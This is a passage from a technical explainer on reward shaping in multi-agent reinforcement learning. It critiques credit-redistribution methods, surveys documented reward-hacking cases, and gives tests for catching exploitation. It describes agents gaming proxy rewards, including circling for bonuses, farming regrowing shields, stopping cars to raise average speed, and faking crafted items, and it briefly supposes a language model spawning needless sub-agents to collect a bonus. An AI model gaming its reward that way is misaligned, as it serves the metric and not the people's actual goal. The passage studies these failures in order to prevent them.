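The step weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. Suppose an episode with two agents and two steps ends with a score of 10. The network gives the first step a weight of 0.3, split evenly between the agents, and the second step a weight of 0.7, split 80 to 20 in favor of the first agent. The first agent receives 1.5 + 5.6 = 7.1, and the second receives 1.5 + 1.4 = 2.9.

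The network sets the weights using the agents' observations and actions and how the episode ended. It is trained to predict final scores and, as a side task, which action each agent took. Removing either the information about the ending or the side task made learning slower or less stable.

Kapoor and colleagues compared TAR² with four other redistribution methods on three football exercises and three combat scenarios. TAR² reached the highest returns in all six. In the football exercises, it also matched or beat hand-designed rewards given at every step.

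### Does redistribution keep the best policy?

Kapoor and colleagues also claim that TAR² preserves the optimal policies because its rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. In their proof, each agent receives the team's reward plus its share, and the potential is the part of that share the agent has received so far. The reward added at each step is then the difference between successive potentials, as the theorem requires.

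But this potential depends on the final score, which isn't known until the episode ends, so the same state can have different potentials in different episodes. It also isn't zero at the end, so the bonuses add up to the agent's share of the final score instead of a constant. The agent's behaviour affects both the score and the share.

Suppose an agent can steer the team toward either of two results:

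| | Final score | Agent's share | Score plus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 10 | 20% | 12 |
| Second result | 8 | 60% | 12.8 |

The agent does better with the second result, although the team does worse. If its share were 20 percent in both cases, it would get 12 from the first result and 9.6 from the second, so it would prefer the first. The guarantee therefore depends on what the network has learned about who deserves credit.

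A second claim, that each agent's policy moves in the same direction as under the original reward, fails for the same reason. The proof treats the agent's share as a fixed scaling factor, but the share varies between episodes. The agent's share alone is worth 2 in the first result and 4.8 in the second.

A later version of the paper, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, states that the guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, because a separate step forces the shares to add up to the team's reward. But shares that add up correctly can still lead agents to a poor result, as they did in the bar problem, where the equal split of each night's takings also added up to G.

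*Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer) also shows, with a simple example, that agents can learn different policies from their own redistributed rewards than from shared ones. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn, when describing one of their comparison methods, that rewarding each agent only for its own contribution can make the agent greedy.

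The experimental results still stand, and TAR² may well divide credit sensibly in football exercises, where it is fairly easy to identify the agents that contribute most to a goal. A designer who uses it should still check the team's score, as with any shaped reward, and should be more suspicious of long episodes than short ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, which studies rewards that each cover several steps, found that redistribution gets harder as the number of steps per reward increases.

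### Letting match results set the weights

In the methods so far, a network estimates part of the reward. A designer can also write several simple shaping rewards by hand and let training decide how much each should count. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, did this at DeepMind with simulated two-against-two soccer. Each player received a weighted sum of four rewards:

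- a reward for scoring a goal
- a penalty for conceding one
- a reward for moving toward the ball
- a reward for sending the ball toward the opponents' goal.

Players receive the last two rewards at nearly every moment, which helps beginners, but a player rewarded only for moving toward the ball will chase it and ignore its teammate.

Within each match, the players learned from their own weighted sums. Across matches, Liu and colleagues kept a population of 32 players, drew four at random for each match, and rated them by their results. When a player's expected win rate against another fell below 47 percent, it could be replaced by a copy of the stronger player, including its reward weights, with small random changes. A set of weights therefore spread only if players trained on it won matches.

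The relative weight on moving toward the ball fell quickly. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to nothing at first and grew again late in training, so the players learned to attack before they learned to defend. Early on, teammates crowded around the ball, but later they spread out and made more long passes. In one test, a player had the ball, two opponents stood in front, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. Over 100 episodes of each version, the player completed 0 and 31 passes after 5 billion steps of training, and 76 and 56 after 80 billion.

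Each of the four rewards also had its own discount factor, which evolved along with the weights. Players act every 0.05 seconds, so a goal ten seconds away is 200 steps away. A discount factor of 0.99 leaves 13 percent of the goal's value, while 0.9 leaves less than a billionth. A single factor would have to suit both distant goals and the next step toward the ball. With separate factors, the players came to look further ahead for goals and only a short way ahead for chasing the ball.

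Players with the separate factors reached a goal difference of 0.2 against a fixed set of opponents after 15 billion steps, while players with a single factor took 35 billion. The players with separate factors finished with a lower score against those opponents, but had the highest tournament rating of all the players in the study.

Selecting weights by match results, which the shaping rewards cannot change, protects this method from exploitation. A cooperative team could select weights by G in the same way. However, the method takes a lot of computation, and evolution can only reweight rewards that the designer has thought of.

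### When every agent trains its own shaping

Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested a version with no outer level of selection. Each agent had a small network that computed a bonus from the agent's own observations and action, and this network trained alongside the policy. The task had three agents, three landmarks and episodes of 25 steps. The team lost reward for distance from the landmarks and for collisions.

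Akella compared this with two standard methods, MAPPO, in which a central critic receives the global state during training, and IPPO, in which each agent learns alone. Both used hand-written bonuses for covering and approaching landmarks. Akella ran each method three times, training for 5,000 episodes per run.

| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |
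| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Learned bonuses | −24.20 | 0.888 |

Akella concludes that learned shaping cannot overcome the basic limits of decentralised learning because the other agents keep changing, the number of joint actions grows exponentially, and individual rewards are misaligned with the team's.

The experiment supports the much narrower conclusion that one design of bonus network did not help independent agents in one task. The relevant comparison for shaping is between the last two rows, and with three runs each, their one-point difference could easily be chance. The larger gap is between MAPPO and the other two, so learned shaping cannot have caused it.

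That larger gap is also hard to interpret. The task's own reward consists entirely of penalties, so MAPPO's positive score of 1.92 must include bonuses. The method with the highest reward also covered the fewest landmarks, which is odd. Akella attributes this to better positioning, but the three scores may instead include different terms. According to the paper's text, all three methods received the hand-written bonuses, but its list of settings omits them for the learned version. MAPPO also had a higher learning rate and more updates per batch of data.

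The paper never states the bonus networks' training objective. This matters because a network trained to raise its agent's total reward can succeed by producing larger bonuses, whatever the agent does. In the soccer experiment, by contrast, a player whose weights only inflated its reward would gain no advantage in matches.

One of Akella's three reasons is that agents with purely local bonuses *need not* reach the best result for the team. That is correct, but it doesn't show that they cannot. DeepMind's players learned separately, without a central critic, and still learned to pass. Colby and colleagues' rovers improved on G using only their own observations and the broadcast score. In both cases the real result still influenced what the agents learned. Akella also attributes the failure to agents lacking access to each other's positions, but in this task they observe them. The paper acknowledges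 that it covers only one environment, one team size and one network design.

### How agents end up where the estimate is wrong

Any loopholes in a hand-written reward stay the same during training, whereas an estimated reward has errors throughout, and these change as the estimator learns. Training then favours actions whose value is overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and a network estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5, or about 2.5 with 100 actions. The algorithm shifts the policy toward the action with the highest estimate, even though it is no better than the rest.

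This is worse in teams because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In Castellini and colleagues' grids, each agent has five moves, so three agents have 125 joint actions and eight have 390,625. The network will be trained on few of these in any given state.

If the network overrates an action, it can learn from the low real score when agents try it. But agents stop choosing an action that the network underrates, so no new data arrives to correct the error. The most persistent errors are in the counterfactual term, because it concerns something the agent did not do. As policies settle, the alternatives become rarer in the data, but the reward still depends on estimates of them.

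Because the method subtracts this term, an agent's reward is too high when the estimate is too low. Suppose the street passes 50 cars a minute and would have passed 60 if B had followed its default cycle, so B's true difference reward is −10. A network trained on few examples of the default cycle in such heavy traffic might predict 35, giving B a reward of +15. Within a single step, the error doesn't change which action earns B the most reward, since it is the same whatever B does. Over many steps, however, B can learn to create traffic in which the network underestimates how many cars would pass under the default cycle.

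Castellini and colleagues looked for such blind spots by testing the networks on data from the trained agents' own behaviour and on data sampled evenly from all possible states and actions. In the rover task, the reward network's errors on the evenly sampled data grew with team size, which may explain why its agents performed worse than those using the true formula. COMA's critic overestimated most values in the rover task and underestimated them in the predator task. In larger predator teams, the critic's errors became very small, yet the agents performed badly. The critic had apparently learned to predict the values of a poor policy accurately, so a low prediction error on the agents' own data does not guarantee that the reward is sound.

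They also suspect that the policies may settle before the network becomes accurate, so that better estimates come too late to change them. Continuing some random exploration helps, and so does sometimes making an agent take its default action in a real trial, which replaces a guess about the counterfactual with a measurement. The Exploratory Gaussian Reward goes further and rewards rovers for visiting places where its estimate is uncertain. All of these methods reduce performance somewhat during training, which on a real street would make traffic worse for drivers.

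## How agents exploit shaped rewards, and the known cases

Most documented cases of exploitation involve hand-written rewards rather than learned ones, and in many of them only one agent was learning. A team can exploit a shaped reward in the same ways a single agent can, and in a few ways that require teammates.

### Bonuses an agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 20 in ten steps, or circle a loop that pays a bonus of 1 every four steps. A bonus b that arrives now and then again every k steps is worth

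b + γᵏb + γ²ᵏb + … = b / (1 − γᵏ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the loop is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 25. The goal is worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 18, so the best policy under this reward is to circle forever.

An agent may keep circling for a bonus of 1 instead of reaching a goal worth 20, because each time it compares the bonus only with the value it would lose by taking one more lap. A lap delays the goal by four steps, which lowers the goal's discounted value by about 4 percent, or 0.71. Any bonus above 0.71 makes the lap worthwhile. The agent is then back where it started and faces the same choice, so it takes another lap.

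With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 2.9 and the goal 7.0, so the agent goes to the goal. But designers raise γ when goals are far away, and a higher γ also makes endless loops more valuable. If episodes are instead undiscounted and limited to 100 steps, the agent can circle 22 times and still reach the goal, for a total of 42. A designer who checks only whether the agent reaches the goal will not notice the circling.

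The best-known reward loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a single agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their account of the first experiments, quoted by Klassen, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far off, a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer on one half of the lap, for which the agent is rewarded, and takes it 60 metres back on the other half without a penalty.

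Later papers describe the case differently. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the bicycle as circling the goal. On a perfect circle around the goal, the bicycle would never get closer to it, so the agent would not have received the bonus that Randløv and Alstrøm describe.

Another single agent exploited the scoring in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. The researchers who trained the agent used the game's points as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets that reappeared in time for each lap. It kept catching fire and hitting other boats, and it never finished the course, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

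The clearest loop involving several agents comes from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damage and kills. *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021) lists the values as one point per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for winning.

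Some enemy units have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that agents left these enemies alive when they could have killed them, let the shields recover, and then shot the shields down again. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this behavior developing in a scenario where three units that shoot from a distance face five that are stronger up close. After brief training, the team won almost every battle. Later, its return rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable.

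A rough calculation suggests why the team might delay winning. With the paper's discount factor of γ = 0.99, putting off the last kill and the win by one step reduces their combined 210 points by 1 percent, or 2.1 points. The team gains by waiting if it can shoot away more than 2.1 points of regrown shield per step. If the reward had subtracted each point of shield as it grew back, as a potential-based reward would, letting shields regrow and shooting them away again would have earned nothing.

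An agent can also collect a bonus repeatedly by standing still, which is a loop with k = 1. At γ = 0.99, a bonus received at every step has a discounted total of 100 times its size. Two rovers that receive such a bonus for being beside a target may therefore wait there indefinitely, even if the target needs three.

Marklund and colleagues show how small such a bonus can be. Their hypothetical agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state. Occasionally it can move to an intermediate state, for a reward of −1, and from there to a goal, for a reward of 100, after which it starts again. If the opportunity comes once in 100 steps on average, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

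Suppose a designer tries to encourage progress by making the intermediate state worth 5 instead of −1. A full round earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance to reach it rare enough, even a slight confusion between a state's reward and its long-term value makes the agent get stuck this way. The proof covers only this example, though they expect the problem wherever an agent can stay at a halfway point but cannot return to the goal often.

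Exploration bonuses can fail in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokémon Red that received a reward whenever the screen looked new. It stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. The designer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

### Rewards for events that may not help

In the standard example of an exploited shaped reward, a soccer-playing agent that was rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay next to it and touch it as often as possible. Touching the ball is usually part of good soccer, but a player can do it without helping the team. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on potential-based shaping attributes the example to David Andre and Astro Teller.

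*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a team of eleven players evolved for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, with a scoring system that would have made it pointless to tap the ball repeatedly for reward. In each game, getting near the ball counts for at most a thousandth of a point, kicking it for at most a hundredth, and each goal for a whole point, so no amount of kicking can make up for a missing goal. In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller add that a kick improves the score only if the ball rolls out of kicking range, which rules out tapping. They may have written these rules after seeing a player tap the ball for reward, but they don't mention such behaviour in either version.

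Capping a bonus in this way also works against loops. The infinite sum in the loop calculation depends on every lap earning the full bonus. With the cap, the total bonus can never exceed a hundredth of the reward for a goal, which is too little to justify delaying one.

Game scores often reward events that only sometimes lead to winning. A player wins NetHack, a dungeon game, by retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead. Those agents played alone. In a multiagent case, two simulated cooks together collected rewards for making worthless soup. A language model given a bonus for delegating could similarly collect it by creating sub-agents it doesn't need.

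Agents sometimes collect a reward for something they have not done. Dharna and colleagues recount work in which an agent playing Minecraft received a reward when a target item appeared in its inventory. The agent found that if it clicked an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item appeared there, although the agent had not crafted it and could not use it. It collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but without a real table it could not go on to make a pickaxe.

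### The car that stopped to raise the average speed

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a less obvious case in simulated traffic, where cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. A learned policy controls the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true objective is a short average journey time, but the policy is trained to raise the average speed.

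Small neural networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped cars and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

To see how both averages can rise, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is waiting on the ramp.

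| | The ramp car merges | The ramp car stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the other 20 cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Average speed of all 21 | 25 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Time for the other 20 to travel 1 km | 40 s | 33 s |
| Time for the ramp car | 40 s | 600 s |
| Average time | 40 s | 60 s |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by counting as zero, but its journey time has no upper limit.

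This case often appears in discussions of multiagent systems, but it involves one learner, even when that learner controls several cars. Stopping one car improves a system-wide number even though it halts that car's own journey, so giving each car a share of that number would not have helped.

The obvious fix is to penalise a car for standing still. *Z-Merge* (2025), which trains several merging vehicles, includes such a penalty, which grows as a vehicle approaches the end of the ramp lane. It also penalises vehicles for lengthening the queues on the ramp and the highway.

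### Idle agents under a shared reward

A shared reward goes to every agent, including those that did nothing. Whether this encourages idleness depends on who bears the cost of working. Suppose an agent can raise the team's output by 10 at a cost of 2 in fuel. If the system reward G includes the fuel and every agent receives G, working raises the agent's reward by 8. If n agents split the output equally and each pays for its own fuel, working changes the agent's reward by

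10/n − 2

In a team of four, the agent gains 0.5 by working. In a team of ten, it loses 1 by working, so it learns to stay idle, although the team loses 8 each time it does. Economists call this free-riding. Rewarding the agent for its full effect on output, minus the fuel it uses, would remove the problem.

Agents can become idle even when the reward doesn't penalize effort. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). After one agent learns something useful, a second agent's exploration can interfere with it and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to stay idle.

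For example, suppose one of two soccer players scores with 40 percent of its shots and the other with 10 percent. Each shot the weaker player takes in place of its teammate lowers the team's expected score by 0.3 goals, so it stops shooting and never gets the practice that might have made it just as good.

A difference reward doesn't solve this. If the teammate would have taken the shot in the weaker player's absence, the weaker player earns 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for shooting and 0 for keeping away. Sunehag and colleagues instead trained a network to express the team's expected return as a sum of one term per agent, with each agent choosing actions by its own term. Strictly speaking, a lazy agent trained on G is a learning failure rather than a case of exploiting a shaped reward, because G is the only reward it receives.

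An idle agent may also be doing the right thing. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes another StarCraft scenario, in which six units face 24 weaker ones. The team learned to send one or two units to draw most of the enemies to the far side of the map, where those units died, while the rest hid in a corner. The hidden group then attacked from behind and won. A penalty for inactivity would have discouraged this strategy.

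A whole team can be rewarded for work that something else does. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without any shaped reward. The reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the units had left the area in which the agents controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well. The designers closed this loophole by changing what happened at the boundary. Because the victories were real, a reward based only on winning was the same whether the agents or the built-in AI had won them.

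### Gains at other agents' expense

When traffic light B holds its green too long, its local reward rises by 5 cars a minute, but the street as a whole loses 5. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. With typical payoffs, betraying a cooperative partner raises a player's own reward from 3 to 5 but lowers the total from 6 to 5.

Dharna and colleagues report that agents trained independently on a repeated version of this game betrayed each other continually. Agents trained with an algorithm called LOLA, which accounts for how an agent's actions will change what the other learns, learned tit-for-tat instead. They began by cooperating and betrayed only a partner that had betrayed them. The rewards were the same in both cases, so a designer can sometimes reduce selfish behaviour by changing the learning algorithm. This works only if the agents meet repeatedly and can respond to each other.

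*RACE-SM* (2024) studied selfishness in a single learning car that merges into simulated human traffic. When the reward ignored the surrounding drivers, the car had few collisions but drove in ways that the paper describes as socially unacceptable and unsafe for real roads. Adding the other drivers' interests to the reward made the car choose better gaps. In almost every merge, the car behind would then have taken more than ten seconds to hit it if both cars kept their speeds.

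Local rewards do not always cause this kind of harm. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch (1999) trained teams of foraging robots with three rewards: a local reward based on each robot's own performance, a team reward based on the team's performance, and a shaped reward for taking actions suitable for the situation. The local and shaped rewards gave statistically similar results, and both outperformed the team reward.

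Balch's experiment is therefore a success for shaped rewards, although it is sometimes listed among the failures. Local rewards may suit foraging because an object that one robot brings home usually also counts for the team. But on the crowded beach, an agent that improved its own reward made things worse for everyone around it.

A reward based on comparing two agents can rise because one of them does worse. Dharna and colleagues give an example from PAIRED, a method that trains three agents together. One agent sets practice tasks and the other two attempt them. The task-setter's reward is the difference between the other two agents' scores, which is meant to produce tasks that are possible but not yet mastered by the weaker agent.

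In a robotics experiment, the task-setter could apply forces to the robot while it moved. It appeared to push harder on the agent meant to be learning and to make things easier for the other. The gap between their scores grew, but the training did not work. The researchers did not fully establish how the task-setter told the two agents apart. The rover that blocked the narrow pass exploited its difference reward in a similar way, because it gained by making the team do badly without it.

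### When no exploitation is possible

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out exploitation however the agent learns. Write S(π) for the average return that policy π earns under the substitute, and G(π) for its average return under the true reward. The substitute is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

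S(π) > S(π′) but G(π) < G(π′)

If no such pair exists, an agent that improves its substitute return can never lower its true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot never partly cleans a room. Any plan that scores higher on this substitute reward cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true total never falls. If the designer rewards only the attic, the substitute ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though those two rooms together are worth twice as much.

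Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. Consider two policies:

| | Substitute return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic 60% of the time, nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic 50% of the time, the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The substitute ranks the first policy higher, although its true return is less than half as large.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose among all stochastic policies, a substitute reward is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the substitute.

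The reason is that a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Small changes in the policy's action probabilities shift these frequencies in many directions. Unless the two rewards rank all policies alike, at least one of these shifts raises one return and lowers the other.

The theorem assumes a single agent, finitely many states and actions, and an environment that stays the same. It also applies to one member of a team if that member observes the full state and its teammates' policies are fixed. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The difference reward in a one-step game passes for the same reason. Stepping-stone rewards and most local rewards fail. A designer who uses a reward that fails gives up the guarantee in exchange for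 faster learning.

However, Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always a substitute reward that is unhackable and not constant, yet ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this holds only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. If they do, every non-constant reward rises or falls steadily along the line, so any two such rewards rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite order.

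The 2026 paper also extends the theory to learned models of the environment, which designers may use to estimate what a team would have scored without one agent. A model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the opposite way from the real environment. When agents can choose from a large, continuous set of policies, essentially any imperfect model is exploitable unless it happens to rank them the same way as the real environment. Restricting agents to a finite list of policies guarantees safety for rewards, but not for learned models.

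Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that exploited flaws in the model it was trained in. It trained entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom and learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs. Moving that way does not stop them in the real game.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable reward too strict to be useful. A reward fails the definition if any bad pair of policies exists, even one that training is unlikely to find, and almost every practical reward fails. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition conservative.

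Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from a *base policy*, some existing behaviour that the designer has in mind. They call a substitute reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising such a substitute and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy earned.

Their definition explains why average speed looked like a sensible goal for the merging cars. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys when the automated cars drive roughly as people do, but not when they do not merge. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on their own learned policies and found it was negative.

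Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that an agent can safely improve on the base policy if its reward includes a large enough penalty for departing from that policy. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. They recommend basing the penalty on the states the agent visits as well as the actions it takes. In four realistic tests, including the traffic simulation, this worked better than the usual penalty on actions alone.

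The approach is harder to apply to tightly coupled tasks. If the base policy never gets enough rovers to a target, the true reward is always zero and correlates with nothing. The approach is most useful for improving a team that already works.

### How common is it?

Nobody knows how often shaped rewards lead to exploitation, because the published cases are not a representative sample. Dharna and colleagues collected surprising stories and did not count the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. The evidence also varies from case to case.

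| Case | Who was learning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle riding in circles | One agent | The researchers' own description |
| Boat circling a lagoon | One agent | The researchers' own description |
| Player touching the ball | Probably a team | Second-hand, and missing from the published paper |
| StarCraft shields | Several agents | A first-hand account and published training curves |
| Stopped merging cars | One policy | A controlled experiment |
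| Lazy agent | Several agents | Published experiments |
| Task-setter favouring one agent | Three agents | A first-hand account, with the cause uncertain |

Pan and colleagues tested nine substitute rewards in four simulated environments and found that five led to a lower true reward. They deliberately built all nine to be flawed, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often rewards fail when designers try to get them right. The tests do show that a flawed reward may do no harm. In the traffic simulation, for example, penalizing hard acceleration too lightly caused no problem, but penalizing lane changes too lightly did.

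Researchers use the same reward in many scenarios of the StarCraft benchmark, so it is possible to count the scenarios in which agents exploit it. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested 14 and reports that the agents mastered all but one, in which they exploited the enemies' shields. The enemies had shields in some of the other scenarios too. The agents may have exploited them in only one because their three units had to shoot and retreat, which gave the shields time to recover, whereas a battle between evenly matched sides ends too quickly. A designer who had checked the reward only in the other scenarios would have thought it was sound.

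Exploitation may also be more common than the published record suggests. Researchers who notice a loophole usually fix it and report the final version. Others may never notice, because many training curves show only the reward the agents receive. The shield exploit was visible because the researchers plotted the win rate separately, and Foerster's team found its exploit by watching the battles.

The rate probably also depends on how capable the learner is. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks often earned more of the substitute reward and less of the true one. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. Longer training could have a similar effect. In one Atari game, both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell while the substitute kept rising. More precise control also lowered the true reward in the traffic task, while the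 substitute stayed about the same. A shaped reward that works well with a small network can therefore fail when the designer retrains the team with a larger one.

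## Testing a shaped reward before and during training

A designer has to test a shaped reward again whenever the learner changes. Several useful tests need no training and use much less compute than a failed run, so it makes sense to do them first.

### Write down G first

Before adding any bonus, the designer should write G as separate code that bonuses, discounting and rescaling cannot change. On the street with three lights, G could be the number of cars that pass the junctions between 8 and 9 a.m. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) follows this rule in a cooking game, selecting policies by the game's own undiscounted score and logging each named bonus separately.

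It also helps to choose one or two figures that G leaves out, such as the longest wait on a side street. These figures play no part in training, but they may later show that G was a poor measure.

### Change one action and compare

An aligned reward rises exactly when G does after a change in one agent's action. A designer can check this by sampling:

1. Pick a situation and an agent, and calculate the agent's reward and G.
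2. Change only that agent's action and calculate both again.
3. Note whether the two moved in the same direction.
4. Repeat many times and work out the share of cases that agree, leaving out changes that affect neither.

Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, evaluate rewards without training agents on them. Their method displays the trade-off between how well a reward coordinates the agents and how hard it makes each agent's learning problem. The result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a designer can tell a bad reward from a bad learner. In a rover task with unreliable movement, they could select good rewards about a hundred times faster than with full simulations.

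The beach problem of Devlin and colleagues is simple enough to do one comparison by hand. Suppose an agent moves from a section with 40 agents to one with 20, and nobody else moves:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's local reward | 0.132 | 1.046 | +0.914 |
| Agent's difference reward | −0.016 | −0.103 | −0.087 |
| Combined output of the two sections | 1.281 | 1.194 | −0.087 |

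The other three sections stay the same, so G also falls by 0.087. This pair counts against the local reward and in favour of the difference reward.

Repeating the calculation for other section sizes produces a small map of where the local reward can be trusted. "Same" means that it moves in the same direction as G:

| Agent leaves a section of | For a section of 4 | For a section of 20 | For a section of 40 |
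|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Opposite | Same | Same |
| 20 | Same | Opposite | Opposite |
| 40 | Same | Opposite | Opposite |

The local reward is wrong about every move between two crowded sections, and most moves are of this kind when 100 agents share five sections. If agents choose sections at random, the local reward agrees with G on about 1 percent of moves. In the best arrangement, with 72 agents on one section and 7 on each of the others, it agrees on 28 percent, because it correctly gives each of the 28 agents outside the crowd a lower reward for leaving its section.

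The share therefore depends on which situations the designer samples. Random situations are a reasonable start, but the designer should repeat the test later with situations that agents encounter during training.

A high share can also be misleading because training pushes agents toward whatever raises their reward. This can include situations where the reward and G disagree, even if they are rare in a random sample. The pairs in which the agent's reward rises most are therefore the most important to check.

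In a task with many steps, the designer has to play out the rest of the episode after each change and compare the totals. Otherwise the test would miss cases like the rover that gains by blocking a narrow pass.

### Look for loops and check who gets paid

In a small environment, the designer can list the states and the reward for each move between them, then use a standard graph algorithm to find any loop whose rewards add up to more than zero. Changing one action will rarely reveal such a loop, because it takes several actions to complete.

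With discounting, a positive total is only a reason to investigate further, because a valid potential can give the agent a gain now and an equal loss later. The designer should compare the full return from looping forever with the return from finishing the task.

In larger environments, which have too many states to list, the designer can train an agent on the bonuses without G, set a long time limit, and watch what the agent repeats. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review by Fouad Bahrpeyma, recommends testing for profitable loops and for potentials left over at the end of an episode, and training with deliberately wrong bonuses to measure how much damage they do.

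When several agents cause an event together, the designer should list which of them receive the bonus. Suppose a target needs three rovers. If only the last to arrive gets the bonus, each rover does better by letting the others go first, and all three may wait. If every rover in range gets it, a fourth rover gains by joining even though it adds nothing.

### What to record during training

The most useful record is a plot of G beside the shaped return, both measured at the same points in training. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) pause at each checkpoint and run 200 episodes with random exploration switched off. At a success rate of 85 percent, the standard error over 200 episodes is about 2.5 percentage points, so a three-point dip could easily be sampling noise.

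The designer should also log each bonus separately. Bahrpeyma points out that software that automatically rescales the combined reward can change the balance between the task reward and the bonuses.

Another warning sign is a rising ratio of bonus events to G. Suppose rovers earn a bonus for reaching a target before their partners. Early in training, they make 300 such arrivals and observe 10 targets. Later they make 900 and observe 9. Arrivals per observed target have risen from 30 to 100, so the rovers have become better at earning the bonus without improving at the task.

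Someone should also watch whole episodes, as Foerster's team did with its StarCraft battles, especially those with the highest shaped returns.

One training run is not enough to test a shaped reward. If agents discover a loophole in one run out of five on average, there is about a one-in-three chance that it won't appear in five runs, and about a one-in-ten chance that it won't appear in ten. A single run can also misrepresent a setting's effect. Keddouri and colleagues trained once at each of several values of a smoothing setting, and the final success rate was 42 percent at 0.1, 86 percent at 0.2 and 57.5 percent at 0.3. They acknowledge that they cannot explain such swings with only one run per value.

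The run at 0.3 reached 85.5 percent before it declined, so saving copies of the agents during training is worthwhile. The designer should choose among the copies by G alone and then measure the chosen copy again on new episodes, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

If G is a match result, it also depends on the opponents. Liu and colleagues found three soccer teams in which A won or drew 59.7 percent of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1 percent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 percent against A. A designer who tested A only against B would overestimate it. Liu and colleagues therefore evaluated new players against all three teams.

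| Shaped return | G | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The bonus is helping, or at least doing no harm |
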